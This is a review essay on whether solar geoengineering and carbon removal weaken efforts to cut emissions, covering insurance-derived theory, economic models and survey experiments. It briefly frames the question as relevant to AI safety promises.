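# Moral hazard and mitigation deterrence: the evidence from solar geoengineering and carbon removal, and its bearing on AI safety

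## The fear that a technical fix weakens the effort to cut emissions

Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions at their source, for example by burning less coal, oil and gas. It has been the main aim of international climate policy for decades, but progress has been slow, so interest has grown in three other kinds of technology. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Carbon dioxide removal (CDR) takes carbon dioxide out of the air. Carbon capture and storage (CCS) catches the gas at a power plant or factory before it reaches the air. Critics fear that the promise of such a fix weakens the will to cut emissions now, and that the fix may then turn out to be partial, late or unavailable. This fear is most often called "moral hazard" or "mitigation deterrence". Technical promises about AI safety raise the same question.

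### The technologies and their present scale

The most studied form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Aircraft or other carriers would release fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, to reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. In *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies*, Blackstock, Battisti and colleagues (2009) expected cooling within a year and estimated the direct cost of any one of several sunlight-reflecting schemes at around $30 billion a year, about 0.05 percent of world output at the time.

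SAI masks warming but doesn't remove carbon dioxide, which would keep dissolving into the sea and making it more acidic. The particles fall out of the air, so someone has to keep replacing them. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2026), if a deployment stopped, the climate would return close to its unmasked state within one or two decades, and after a large deployment, a change that fast would probably do serious damage.

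Nobody is doing solar geoengineering today on a scale that would affect the climate. McKinnon's *Solar radiation modification* (October 2026) reported that Britain is the largest public funder of the research and that small outdoor experiments there are imminent. The British government says it does not support deployment and has no plans for it. But at least one company, Stardust Solutions, aimed to be able to deploy it within this decade, according to *UK 'not in favor' of dimming the sun* (Mathiesen, 2025).

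CDR is any human activity that takes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere and stores it durably. The established methods are planting forests and restoring soils and wetlands. Newer methods include biochar (charcoal worked into soil), enhanced weathering (spreading crushed rock that reacts with carbon dioxide), machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air for burial, and bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which burns plants for energy and buries the carbon dioxide released. These methods act on the cause of warming, but they are slow, many compete for land or energy, and forests release their stored carbon when they burn.

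Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, put total removal at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, about 5 percent of gross carbon dioxide emissions. Forests and other conventional methods account for all but about 2 million tonnes of that. Removal by newer methods has been growing by 40 percent a year, although developers have built only a fifth of the capacity they planned in recent years.

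CCS is easy to confuse with removal because the two share equipment. A plant separates carbon dioxide from its exhaust and stores it deep underground. If the carbon came from fossil fuel or limestone, this avoids an emission but takes nothing out of the air. It counts as removal only if the carbon came from the air, for instance through recently grown plants. CCS also does nothing about emissions from cars or cattle, and it lets the plant go on burning fuel. The industry-backed Global CCS Institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026) counts 113 commercial projects in operation at the end of July 2026, able to capture 68 million tonnes a year, well under 1 percent of world emissions. According to International Energy Agency data for February 2026, charted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, about 45 of the 62 million tonnes captured each year went into oil fields to push out more crude.

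### Net zero and residual emissions

Global temperature stops rising, roughly speaking, when human activity adds no more carbon dioxide to the air than it removes, a balance called net zero. A net zero plan can still include residual emissions, which it treats as too hard to eliminate and proposes to balance with removals. According to *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, by Markusson, Buck and colleagues, net zero pledges covered nearly 90 percent of national emissions by February 2024, and more than half of the 2,000 largest listed companies had achieved, pledged or proposed a net zero strategy.

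A net target allows countries and companies to rely on removing carbon later instead of cutting emissions now. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and pledges net zero by 2050. It can cut emissions to 5 million tonnes a year and remove 5 million, or cut to 40 million and remove 40 million. Both plans meet the pledge. If only 5 million tonnes of annual removal materialise, the first plan still reaches net zero, but the second leaves net emissions of 35 million tonnes a year, and the country will also have emitted more in the years before 2050. The pledge alone does not show which plan the country is following, and governments and companies largely decide for themselves which of their emissions count as residual.

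Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide is also not always as valuable as avoiding a tonne of emissions. Fossil carbon dioxide warms the climate for millennia, but trees and soils store carbon for only decades or centuries. Some scientists therefore think that only storage lasting at least a thousand years can cancel a fossil emission, while others see value in shorter storage as part of a mix. Edwards and colleagues regard removal as necessary to balance residual emissions and to lower temperatures after a peak. But they report that emissions cuts make up at least 80 percent of the effort to reach net zero across cost-effective scenarios that fit the Paris Agreement.

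### From fire insurance to climate policy

"Moral hazard" began as a nineteenth-century insurance term. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021) recount in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* that its meaning was unsettled from the start. Some writers used it for owners who burned down their own insured buildings, others used it for carelessness, and one complained in 1885 of "a jumble of ideas". Economists later narrowed the term to changes in behaviour that insurance causes and the insurer does not detect. A standard example is an owner who decides against a sprinkler system because the policy covers fire. The owner may do this without wanting the building to burn.

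Keith (2000) applied the idea to the climate in a review of geoengineering research, asking whether merely knowing about a cheap, low-risk method would weaken the political will to cut emissions. Keith defined the hazard as *suboptimal* mitigation, so forgoing a cut is not automatically a harm. As an example, Keith imagined countries that have agreed to limit carbon dioxide to a peak of 600 parts per million and to bring it below 450 by a fixed date. Cuts then cost more than expected, the climate proves more sensitive, and the coalition behind the agreement is barely strong enough to keep to it. Someone proposes a temporary sunshade in space to limit the damage around the peak. The sunshade may be the best policy available, but it may still give governments an excuse to retreat from the agreed cuts.

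By then, policy analysts were already arguing over whether public reports should mention geoengineering. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen did much to end the reluctance to discuss it. In a passage that Hamilton (2011) quotes in *Ethical Anxieties About Geoengineering*, Crutzen wrote that cutting emissions was by far the better course, but that attempts to do so had been "grossly unsuccessful". The same year Ralph Cicerone, another atmospheric chemist, described the worry that solar geoengineering might "undercut human resolve" to deal with the cause of the problem.

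In *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, the legal scholar Lin (2013) made the fullest early case that the worry is justified. Lin argued that if people mistake geoengineering for comprehensive insurance, they may do less to limit their own emissions, and societies may move money and political support away from mitigation. Lin cited evidence that people with health insurance use more medical care, and that higher injury benefits for workers are associated with longer claims and more reported accidents. But even in insurance, the effect depends on the terms of the contract. Actual injury rates do not necessarily rise with benefits, which researchers attribute to insurers charging higher premiums to employers with bad safety records.

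Lin explains that predictions of moral hazard assume that insured people act rationally, control how much care they take, and can be fully compensated with money for their losses. At least two of these assumptions fit climate change poorly. One household's emissions hardly alter the climate it will live in, and a cooler planet with acidic seas and disturbed monsoons would not fully compensate anyone. This seems to weaken Lin's presumption that the insurance findings apply to climate change. The psychological part of the argument may be stronger, since a dramatic fix that sounds cheap is likely to appeal most to people who already doubt climate change and resist mitigation.

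Lin's other precedent was adaptation, which means adjusting to a changed climate, for example by building sea walls. In the 1990s policymakers avoided the subject because they feared it would draw effort away from mitigation, and Al Gore, then a senator, called adaptation "a kind of laziness". Policymakers later accepted adaptation as essential. Mitigation had stalled in the meantime anyway so, as Lin concedes, the episode cannot show whether more talk of adaptation would have set mitigation back.

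McLaren (2016), in *Mitigation deterrence and the "moral hazard" of solar radiation management*, focused instead on how good a substitute the fix is and how good people think it is. Deterrence does the most harm where the two differ. The goals of policy matter too. Closing a coal plant also cleans the local air, which reflective particles in the stratosphere would not do, so a fix that looks adequate for temperature alone may be a poor substitute for mitigation's other benefits. Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018), in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies*, defined mitigation deterrence as the prospect of less or later mitigation because of the introduction or consideration of another climate intervention. Their definition includes unintended effects and leaves open whether the result is harmful.

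### Objections to the term "moral hazard"

Many authors now think "moral hazard" is the wrong name. No insurer has agreed to cover climate damage, no contract exists, and little of the action is hidden, since governments relax their emissions targets in public. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, compare the problem to a lack of self-control, and regret that the word "moral" makes a trade-off between policies sound like a personal failing. They still call the effect itself "clearly real", but prefer the term "crowding out", which economists use when one effort displaces another.

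Another possible term is "risk compensation", which describes people adjusting their behaviour to keep their perceived risk roughly constant, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. Both terms fit individuals well, but "mitigation deterrence" is broader because it also covers lobbying, official targets and the assumptions in a plan. The opposite effect is called crowding in, reverse moral hazard, or the "clarion call". On this view, people who hear that scientists are seriously considering dimming the sun conclude that climate change is worse than they thought, and they support more mitigation.

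### Four claims and the evidence that can test them

People who voice the fear often run together four claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

Members of the public may support less mitigation once they hear of a technical fix. Researchers can test this by telling a random part of a sample about solar geoengineering and then comparing support for a policy such as a carbon tax. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, argue that the control group should also read about climate change, since the subject alone may shift answers. They add that participants should not know the purpose of the study and that researchers should measure behaviour as well as opinions. A non-significant result alone is weak evidence of no effect, and researchers need an equivalence test to show that any effect is smaller than a stated bound. Even a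 well-designed experiment usually measures the effect of a few minutes' reading, which may differ from the effect of years of advertising and party politics.

Experts and officials may also put less effort into cutting emissions. Samples of the general public are weak evidence of how they would respond, because experts and officials know more, face different pressures and make decisions that bind others. The relevant evidence comes from surveys and experiments with negotiators, civil servants and scientists, or from records of their decisions. Samples tend to be small because there are few such people.

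Companies and states may use the promise of a technical fix strategically, whether or not they believe in it. An oil producer can cite future carbon removal to defend a new field without changing any voter's mind. Adaptation offers a precedent. Lin cites an observation that India and China, under pressure to cut their own emissions, found adaptation a convenient way to take the focus off mitigation. Lobbying records, investment plans and case studies can provide evidence about this strategic use. Laboratory games in which players represent countries can test one part of the claim, which is how each party responds when another might deploy the fix alone. Case studies lack a comparison, because nobody can observe what the same company would have done if carbon removal had never been on offer. Motives are also hard to establish. Markusson, Buck and colleagues point out that deterrence can result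 from many actors pursuing their ordinary business, without any of them intending to delay emissions cuts.

Plans may count on removals that never happen, even if nobody's resolve to cut emissions weakens. For example, a ministry includes removals in its 2050 target and plans its emissions around them, but the removals then fail to appear. McLaren has called this sequence "substitution and failure". Researchers can use models of the economy and climate to estimate the extra warming or cost, and audits to compare promises with construction. The early audit figures are poor. Edwards and colleagues find that existing projects and those under construction would give the newer removal methods about 8 million tonnes of yearly capacity in 2030, compared with 42 million in company announcements. Neither method can show whether anyone would have cut emissions faster without the promised removals.

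A survey that finds people still support a carbon tax after reading about a technical fix is evidence only about how those readers respond. It doesn't show what oil companies tell ministers or what governments assume about 2050 in their national plans.

### The dispute over research and public discussion

In 2021 the US National Academies recommended a five-year research programme on solar geoengineering, costing $100 million to $200 million. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) recounts that opponents objected at once, and that mitigation deterrence was a leading concern. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo reason that if information about a technical fix does weaken people's efforts to cut emissions, that is a strong reason not to research it, as well as not to deploy it. If it does not, one of the most prominent objections no longer holds.

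Others believe that holding back for this reason would itself do harm. Wagner and Merk suggest that failing to talk about solar geoengineering may be the greater moral problem. Jebari and colleagues call the moral hazard framing itself a moral hazard, because it presents fixes and mitigation as alternatives when the world will probably need both removal and deep cuts. They add that the insurance analogy misleads policymakers about their choices. An insurer can only price and structure its policies, whereas a government can fund a fix and tighten its emissions rules in the same year. But the fear is that a government will not do both, even though it can.

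Even if solar geoengineering deters some mitigation, that loss might be worth accepting if it is small and the reduction in harm is large. Lin expects deterrence to occur and proposes outside oversight and a rule that makes geoengineering conditional on mitigation. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Solar Climate Intervention* favours research regulated by several countries over either a ban or unregulated research. If Blackstock and colleagues are right, it would be difficult to establish the risk of deterrence before allowing research, because the size of the effect depends largely on what the research finds. They thought few people would see solar geoengineering as a reason to cut emissions less if its side effects proved severe or unpredictable.

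## When economic theory predicts less mitigation, and when more

If a technical fix can prevent some of the same harm as mitigation, it makes sense to mitigate somewhat less. Economists call such options substitutes. A town with a sound flood wall, for example, can sensibly move fewer houses uphill. A fall in mitigation is therefore not a mistake in itself, as Keith recognised. It becomes one when people rely on the fix more than its true chance of working justifies.

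### A worked example

Suppose the world faces 10 units of warming. Mitigation prevents m units at a cost of ½m², so each extra unit costs more to prevent than the last. A fix with no cost or side effects works with probability p. It cancels another g units, where g is 4 if it works and 0 if it fails. The remaining warming causes damage of ½(10 − m − g)², so each extra unit does more damage than the one before. Planners must choose m before they find out whether the fix works.

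Their expected cost is the cost of mitigation plus the damage in each case, weighted by its probability:

½m² + p × ½(6 − m)² + (1 − p) × ½(10 − m)²

The best m is the one at which another unit of mitigation would cost as much as the expected damage it would prevent, which is m = 5 − 2p. Planners should choose 5 if there is no prospect of a fix, and 3 if they rightly regard the fix as certain. If the true chance is one half, the best choice is 4.

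| What planners believe when the true chance is one half | Mitigation chosen | Total cost if the fix works | Total cost if it fails | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fix is certain | 3 | 9 | 29 | 19 |
| The fix has an even chance | 4 | 10 | 26 | 18 |
| There will be no fix | 5 | 13 | 25 | 19 |

Planners who are certain the fix will work do as badly on average as planners who ignore it. But if the fix fails, the confident planners face 7 units of warming and damage of 24.5, while the others face 5 units and damage of 12.5. The tie in expected cost also depends on the example's quadratic form. If damage rose more steeply with warming, perhaps because ice sheets began to collapse, one unit too little mitigation would raise expected cost more than one unit too much.

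If no fix existed, the best policy would cost 25. The overconfident planners' expected cost is 29 − 20p, where p is the true chance that the fix works. They do better than 25 if p is one half, but if p is below one in five, they end up worse off than if nobody had proposed the fix. Critics fear this outcome, which requires both a fix that is unlikely to work and planners who strongly believe in it. An observer who sees mitigation fall from 5 to 4 cannot tell whether the planners are right without knowing p, and nobody knows p for solar geoengineering.

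### What a single planner would do

Economists usually study this trade-off with integrated assessment models, which combine simple models of the world economy and the climate and are used to find the policy with the highest welfare. In *Solar geoengineering, uncertainty, and the price of carbon* (2018), Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Shayegh found that the best policy with solar geoengineering has up to eight percentage points less mitigation, and a carbon price up to 15 percent lower, than the best policy in models without it. They call solar geoengineering an imperfect substitute because it leaves the carbon in place.

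*Optimal Climate Strategy with Mitigation, Carbon Removal, and Solar Geoengineering* (Belaia, 2019) added both fixes to DICE, a widely used model of this kind. Belaia assumed, pessimistically, that the side effects of enough cooling to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide would do as much harm as the warming it offset. Even so, the best policy starts cooling at once, and by 2030 the carbon tax is 30 percent lower than it would be with mitigation alone. Emissions peak slightly later and higher, and take longer to reach zero. The temperature settles at 3°C above the preindustrial level instead of 4°C. If carbon removal is also available, it lowers the concentration of carbon dioxide after mitigation has gone as far as it can, and the planner can then phase out the cooling.

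In both studies, the world mitigates less and is better off. This is weak evidence of how real governments would behave, because the models assume a planner who acts for the whole world, keeps to the plan for centuries and knows what the fix can do.

### A dangerous fix that one country could deploy alone

Mitigation suffers from a free-rider problem. Each country pays the full cost of its emissions cuts but gets only a small part of the benefit, so all countries cut too little. Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, pointed out that solar geoengineering has nearly the opposite problem, which he called the "free driver" problem. It is so cheap that one frightened country could do it for everybody, whether or not the others agree. In the simplest version, cooling costs nothing and each country has its own ideal temperature. The country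 that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for the whole world, and everyone else finds it too cold.

This possibility can increase mitigation. In *The Tuvalu Syndrome*, Millard-Ball (2011) imagined a low-lying island state that faces destruction from rising seas and gains access to cheap aerosol technology. If other countries keep emitting, the island's best option is to deploy it, even if that disrupts rainfall elsewhere. The other countries know this, and if they fear the side effects enough, they will cut emissions until the island no longer wants to deploy.

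In Millard-Ball's model, identical countries act in four stages. They decide whether to join a climate treaty, the members set their mitigation, the non-members set theirs, and finally each country decides whether to geoengineer. The more the world has mitigated by then, the less a country gains from geoengineering. In one version without geoengineering, only three countries join the treaty, however many there are. With a credible threat of harmful deployment, all of them may join. A country that mitigated less than its share would save money but cause another country to deploy, and it would then suffer the side effects.

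The result holds only if those side effects are severe enough compared with the savings from mitigating less. If they are mild, some country deploys geoengineering and mitigation falls, as critics expect. Mitigation can also fail when the threat is severe. If the world is far from the mitigation that would satisfy the island, no single country can close the gap, so each may give up and accept deployment. Even a successful threat produces only enough mitigation to prevent deployment, which is probably less than would be best for the world. Millard-Ball considered an increase in mitigation no more plausible than a decrease.

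The effect on mitigation also depends on how similar countries are. *Mitigation and the Geoengineering Threat* (Moreno-Cruz, 2015) studies two countries that choose mitigation first and geoengineering later. If the countries are similar, the possibility of geoengineering strengthens their incentive to free-ride on each other's mitigation. If they differ, they may mitigate more, because a country that would be harmed by the other's cooling has a strong incentive to prevent it by mitigating. They can even mitigate too much, so an increase in mitigation doesn't prove that policy has improved.

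It is unclear how much of the threat would remain if countries could fight back or make a deal. Heyen and Tavoni (2024), in *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering*, review models in which a country can undo another's cooling, for instance by releasing warming gases. In the simplest of these models, this ability deters the free driver from starting, so a country that has it would have less reason to cut emissions out of fear. Millard-Ball expected the reverse, because countries would cut emissions to avoid a potentially very damaging contest between cooling and warming programmes.

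Lehmann (2023) argues in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* that countries would have good reason to agree on a temperature instead. In one example, one camp wants cooling of two degrees and the other wants warming of one. Without an agreement, they deploy a total of three units of opposing effort to cool the planet by a third of a degree, which they could achieve with a third of a unit if they agreed. The model leaves out mitigation, but if a deal is that attractive, countries may be less afraid of reckless deployment by one of them.

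### Governments that cannot bind their successors

Similar reasoning applies between generations. Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks*, modelled a present generation that decides whether to develop solar geoengineering and how much to mitigate. A later generation then learns how sensitive the climate is and decides how much geoengineering to use. If both generations weigh the side effects in the same way, the present one mitigates less because the option exists. Goeschl et al. treat this as sensible substitution and reject the label "moral hazard" for it.

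Suppose instead that the later generation is inclined to use the technology too much. It might panic in an emergency, listen to an industry that grew out of the research, or feel obliged to use what an earlier generation paid to develop. The present generation cannot forbid this, but it can leave less carbon behind. If the later generation deploys the technology, it will choose one unit less cooling for each unit of mitigation done today. A present generation that cares about its successors therefore mitigates more than it would if it trusted their judgement, and its mitigation increases with the bias it expects.

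It may also mitigate more than it would in a world without solar geoengineering, but this is less certain. The paper's abstract allows for that possibility, whereas its introduction says that a generation that rules out the research always mitigates more than one that makes the technology available. If the expected bias or the cost of the research is high enough, the present generation does best not to develop the technology.

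### *The Geoengineering Put*

In the most detailed recent model, *The Geoengineering Put*, finance scholars Hartzmark and Shue (2026) compare solar geoengineering to a put option, a contract that lets an investor sell a share at a fixed price however far the market falls. Cooling likewise limits the damage from heat. But it leaves the carbon in the air, so the world builds up what they call "ecological debt", the gap between the actual temperature and what it would be without the cooling.

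Their model starts from today's concentration of carbon dioxide, 427 parts per million (ppm), and 1.4°C of warming. At 512 ppm, which corresponds to 2°C, a country that suffers badly from heat either starts cooling the planet or threatens to, and the threat leads others to do it jointly. From then on, the programme holds the temperature at 2°C, whatever the concentration. A global planner cannot stop the cooling but sets a carbon tax equal to the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide will eventually do.

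Once the programme is running, emitting another tonne of carbon no longer raises the temperature. It still makes the sea more acidic and adds to the debt, but it does less harm than before. The optimal carbon tax when deployment begins is therefore 45 percent lower than it would be without geoengineering. It is already 3.4 percent lower today, because carbon emitted now will still be in the air when the cooling starts. Fossil fuel companies are worth 6.5 percent more today and 59 percent more when deployment begins.

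Hartzmark and Shue suggest that this expectation may help explain why actual carbon taxes are so low and fossil fuel companies so valuable, but they have not yet tested the idea against market data. For taxes, the explanation looks weak in the main version of their model. The recommended tax today without geoengineering is about $70 a tonne, and a 3.4 percent cut would lower it by less than $3.

### The risk of sudden termination

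The results change at high concentrations because the programme might stop. It could end because of war, sanctions, a lack of money or the discovery of serious side effects, or because people blamed it for a drought it had not caused. The warming it had masked would then return quickly, which researchers call a termination shock.

Hartzmark and Shue assume that a programme has a 0.5 percent chance of termination in each year of operation and never restarts once stopped. They also assume that the temperature then jumps immediately, which is harsher than the rise over one or two decades in the Royal Society's report. The shock permanently destroys 1 percent of the economy's productive capacity if it comes at 600 ppm, about 5 percent at 700 ppm and 12.5 percent at 800 ppm.

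At 600 ppm, the best carbon tax is $121 a tonne without geoengineering and $33 with geoengineering that can never fail. If geoengineering might be terminated, the tax falls as deployment approaches, then rises as the masked warming builds up. Above about 665 ppm, it is higher than it would be without geoengineering, because each extra tonne would make termination more damaging. Fossil fuel companies lose their advantage at almost the same concentration, 667 ppm.

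This reversal comes very late. Deployment begins at 512 ppm, and for about the next 150 ppm the planner taxes carbon less than in a world without geoengineering. The lower tax helps to raise the concentration further. If a government waited for the danger of termination to renew its interest in mitigation, a large amount of carbon dioxide would already have built up in the atmosphere.

Geoengineering still makes people slightly better off in the main version, by 0.015 percent of consumption as judged from today and 0.19 percent as judged from the start of deployment. It makes them worse off if programmes tend to last only about 25 years and termination is already costly at moderate concentrations. The comparison somewhat favours geoengineering because it counts no harm from side effects while the programme is running.

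### Carbon removal as substitute and complement

In this model, researchers look for a cheap method of carbon removal because the inventor will earn the carbon price for every tonne removed. Geoengineering that can never fail is a substitute for carbon removal, because it lowers the carbon price and so reduces the reward for inventing such a method.

Termination risk gives removal a second use. Removal takes carbon out of the air, which reduces the shock if the cooling programme stops. No other technology in the model can do this. Cheap clean energy, which Hartzmark and Shue represent as nuclear fusion, can stop carbon from accumulating but cannot remove what is already there. At 650 ppm, adding the risk of termination raises the value of a removal patent by 178 percent and that of a fusion patent by 41 percent. In this sense cooling and removal become complements, because greater reliance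 on cooling increases the need for removal.

But a large increase from a low base can still leave the patent on cheap removal worth less than it would be without any geoengineering. If neither breakthrough has happened and the programme is still running, the patent's value stays below that level until the concentration reaches 706 ppm, then exceeds it. This figure is not a physical threshold or a safe limit.

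At 706 ppm the programme would be masking about 1.1°C of warming. Even at the model's untaxed rate of emissions, 3 ppm a year, the concentration would take about 65 years to rise from 512 to 706 ppm. If the programme has a 0.5 percent chance of stopping each year, the chance that it stops within those 65 years is about 28 percent, so the stronger incentive to develop removal could easily come too late. Measured from today, though, the expected wait for cheap removal is only a year longer with geoengineering (50 years rather than 49), partly because the invention often arrives before the cooling starts.

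Cheap removal would not quickly end the need for cooling either. Hartzmark and Shue assume that it costs nothing to run and can take out 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly seven times today's total removal from all methods. That lowers the concentration by only 1.92 ppm a year, so even with no emissions, falling from 650 to 512 ppm would take 72 years. Removal also lowers the carbon price, which encourages new emissions, and without cheap clean energy the concentration stops falling near 644 ppm. Starting from 650 ppm, the chance of switching off the cooling safely before a termination is 47 percent if neither cheap removal nor cheap clean energy has been invented yet, 54 percent if only removal has, and 64 percent if both have.

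### Why the models cannot settle the size of the effect

In these models, mitigation falls when the fix is a good substitute for cutting emissions and a trusted planner controls it. Mitigation can rise when the fix is dangerous and somebody else may use it, or when it masks so much warming that stopping it would be a disaster. Readers can check these conclusions by tracing the incentives in each model.

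The percentages are much less reliable because they depend on quantities nobody has measured, such as the yearly chance of termination, the damage it would do and the date of a breakthrough in carbon removal. Hartzmark and Shue report how their carbon tax changes under other assumptions, always compared with a world without geoengineering.

| Assumption | Carbon tax today | Carbon tax when deployment begins |
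|---|---|---|
| Main version | −3.4% | −45% |
| Climate damage 1.5 times as large | −1.9% | −41% |
| Termination does more damage at moderate concentrations | −2.1% | −31% |
| Termination does no permanent damage to productivity | −4.1% | −51% |
| No breakthrough in energy or removal ever comes | −13.7% | −33% |

The effect on today's carbon tax varies sevenfold across these rows, and the date of deployment matters even more. If the programme starts early enough to hold warming at 1.5°C, the tax today is about 29 percent lower, close to the 30 percent that Belaia found with cooling from the outset. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies may therefore come from when they assume cooling starts.

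All of these estimates also leave out the mistake in the worked example. The planner in *The Geoengineering Put* knows the odds of termination and of each breakthrough, and sets the tax accordingly. The 3.4 percent tax cut is therefore a well-informed choice, like the step from m = 5 to m = 4. A government that overrated the fix would cut the tax further, by an amount that depends on psychology and politics, which the model does not include. The strategic models similarly assume that countries work out one another's best responses correctly. Heyen and Tavoni warn against reading these models as accurate forecasts and want laboratory experiments to test them. In one experiment they review, players who could cool or warm a shared climate overshot and undershot far more than the theory predicted, because they could not tell what the others would do.

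## Survey experiments on solar geoengineering

Economic models can show how much mitigation a well-informed planner would give up for solar geoengineering, but not how ordinary people react to hearing about it. Survey experiments measure that reaction, and most find little change in support for mitigation. Support fell most clearly when participants read texts that described the technology in extreme terms. Two experiments reported a rise in support, but both relied on a doubtful statistical adjustment.

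### How the experiments work

In the standard design, a computer randomly assigns participants to several groups. One group reads a description of solar geoengineering, usually a paragraph or two covering its main risks and benefits. The control group reads something else, or nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions, such as how they would vote on a carbon tax, and in some studies they can also give money away. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and concern about the climate. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text is the likely cause.

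The meaning of that difference depends on the control text. A control text about climate change controls for the effect of merely raising the subject. But if it also recommends wind farms and insulation, it may raise support for mitigation and make the solar geoengineering text look worse by comparison.

Researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary, so that they can compare effects on different outcomes, such as a vote and a donation. They usually call an effect of 0.2 SD small. With an effect of that size, the average person who read the text would score higher than about 58 percent of the control group.

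### Two experiments that reported more mitigation

Merk (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave German participants 10 euros each. They could keep the money or buy carbon offsets, which pay for emissions cuts elsewhere, at one euro per 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Before choosing, all of them read about the greenhouse effect, the warming so far, and two responses to it, mitigation and adaptation. One group also read about stratospheric aerosol injection as a third response, including its risks. Another group instead read extra material about future climate change, so that the length of the text could not explain the result.

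People who read only the basic text bought 4.00 offsets on average. Those who read the extra climate material bought 4.22, and those who read about aerosol injection bought 4.59. None of these differences was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published ranges puts the effect of the aerosol text, compared with the basic text, between 0.1 fewer offsets and 1.3 more. When Merk adjusted for participants' other answers in a regression, the estimate rose to 0.77 extra offsets (p = 0.011).

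Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, found a similar pattern among 1,571 Americans. Half read a short illustrated summary of solar geoengineering, and half read nothing about it. All then said how they would vote on a national carbon tax of $15 a ton, which would cost the average person about $10 a month. Support was 68.7 percent among those who read the summary and 65.5 percent in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.172). After adjustment, the difference was 3.5 percentage points and statistically significant (p = 0.040).

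The increase in support came entirely from people who favour equality over hierarchy (egalitarians) or collective action over individual self-reliance (communitarians). Support among egalitarians was 86.1 percent with the summary and 79.8 percent without it. Among people with hierarchical views, it was about 46 percent either way. Cherry and colleagues acknowledge that, because the control group read nothing, they cannot separate the effect of the summary's content from the effect of reading any extra text.

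Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, object that both regressions adjust for answers people gave after reading the text, which can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose that half the people in each group are keen, say they feel a duty to mitigate, and buy six offsets each, while the rest say they feel no duty and buy two. Suppose also that the text changes nobody's purchases, but leads half of its keen readers to stop saying they feel a duty. Both groups still buy four offsets on average. Among people who say they feel no duty, however, the control group buys an average of two and the text's readers buy 3.3, because some keen people have joined them. A regression that compares people with the same stated sense of duty will therefore wrongly show that the text increased purchases.

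Merk adjusted for answers given after the text, including participants' sense of moral obligation and their belief that offsets work. Cherry and colleagues adjusted for how effective and how damaging people expected the carbon tax to be. The resulting bias could go in either direction and may be small. Adjusting for answers given before the text avoids this bias and makes the estimate more precise.

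Merk excluded 604 of the 1,262 people who completed the experiment, nearly all because they finished in under 12 minutes or answered "don't know" to an important question. If the aerosol text affected who hurried or felt unsure, the remaining groups were no longer alike even before the adjustment.

Without the adjustments, neither experiment demonstrates crowding in, but both are still evidence against a large moral hazard effect. Taken at face value, the unadjusted results are consistent with a fall of at most about a tenth of an offset in Germany, and of one or two percentage points in support for the American tax.

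### Smaller effects are harder to rule out

In *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, Fairbrother (2016) gave a nationally representative British sample a brief introduction to solar geoengineering that mentioned mirrors in space and particles sprayed into the atmosphere. Reading it did not change most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy or their trust in climate science. Among political conservatives who answered the tax question before the trust question, those who had read about solar geoengineering trusted climate science more. Fairbrother links this to conservatives' dislike of regulation, which may lead them to doubt the science that seems to call for it. A remedy that needs less regulation would then make the science easier to accept.

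*In search of weakened resolve* (Austin and Converse, 2021) reports eight experiments with 2,514 people in total, which found no compelling evidence that reading about solar geoengineering or carbon removal had strong or reliable effects on commitment to mitigation. *Geoengineering and Licensing* (Austin, 2020), a master's thesis, reports seven similar experiments with 1,985 people, in which neutral texts reduced neither the urgency people felt about mitigation nor their motivation for environmentally friendly behaviour. The thesis probably covers much of the same work, so the two should not be counted as fifteen separate experiments.

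The eight experiments averaged about 314 participants each. With that many people split into two equal groups, researchers would usually detect an effect of 0.3 SD but would miss an effect of 0.2 SD more than half the time. Studies of this size could therefore easily find "no compelling evidence" even if a small effect existed.

### Donations, petitions and an equivalence test

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo designed their experiment to deal with this problem. Their 2,284 American participants signed up for a study of current topics and did not know that the researchers were interested only in climate change. Everyone read a text about abortion and another about the gene-editing method CRISPR. For the third text, 910 people read about solar geoengineering, 678 about mitigation and 696 about racism. The two climate texts began with the same paragraph on the effects of climate change.

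Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to a climate charity or one of two other charities. They also saw links to three real petitions, one about the climate, and rated their support for a carbon tax and their intention to cut their own emissions within a year. To encourage honest answers, the researchers paid a bonus to people whose answers proved more common than participants had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy as long as everyone else is honest too.

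| Outcome | Read about racism | Read about mitigation | Read about solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Average gift to the climate charity | 3.16 pence | 3.32 pence | 3.40 pence |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

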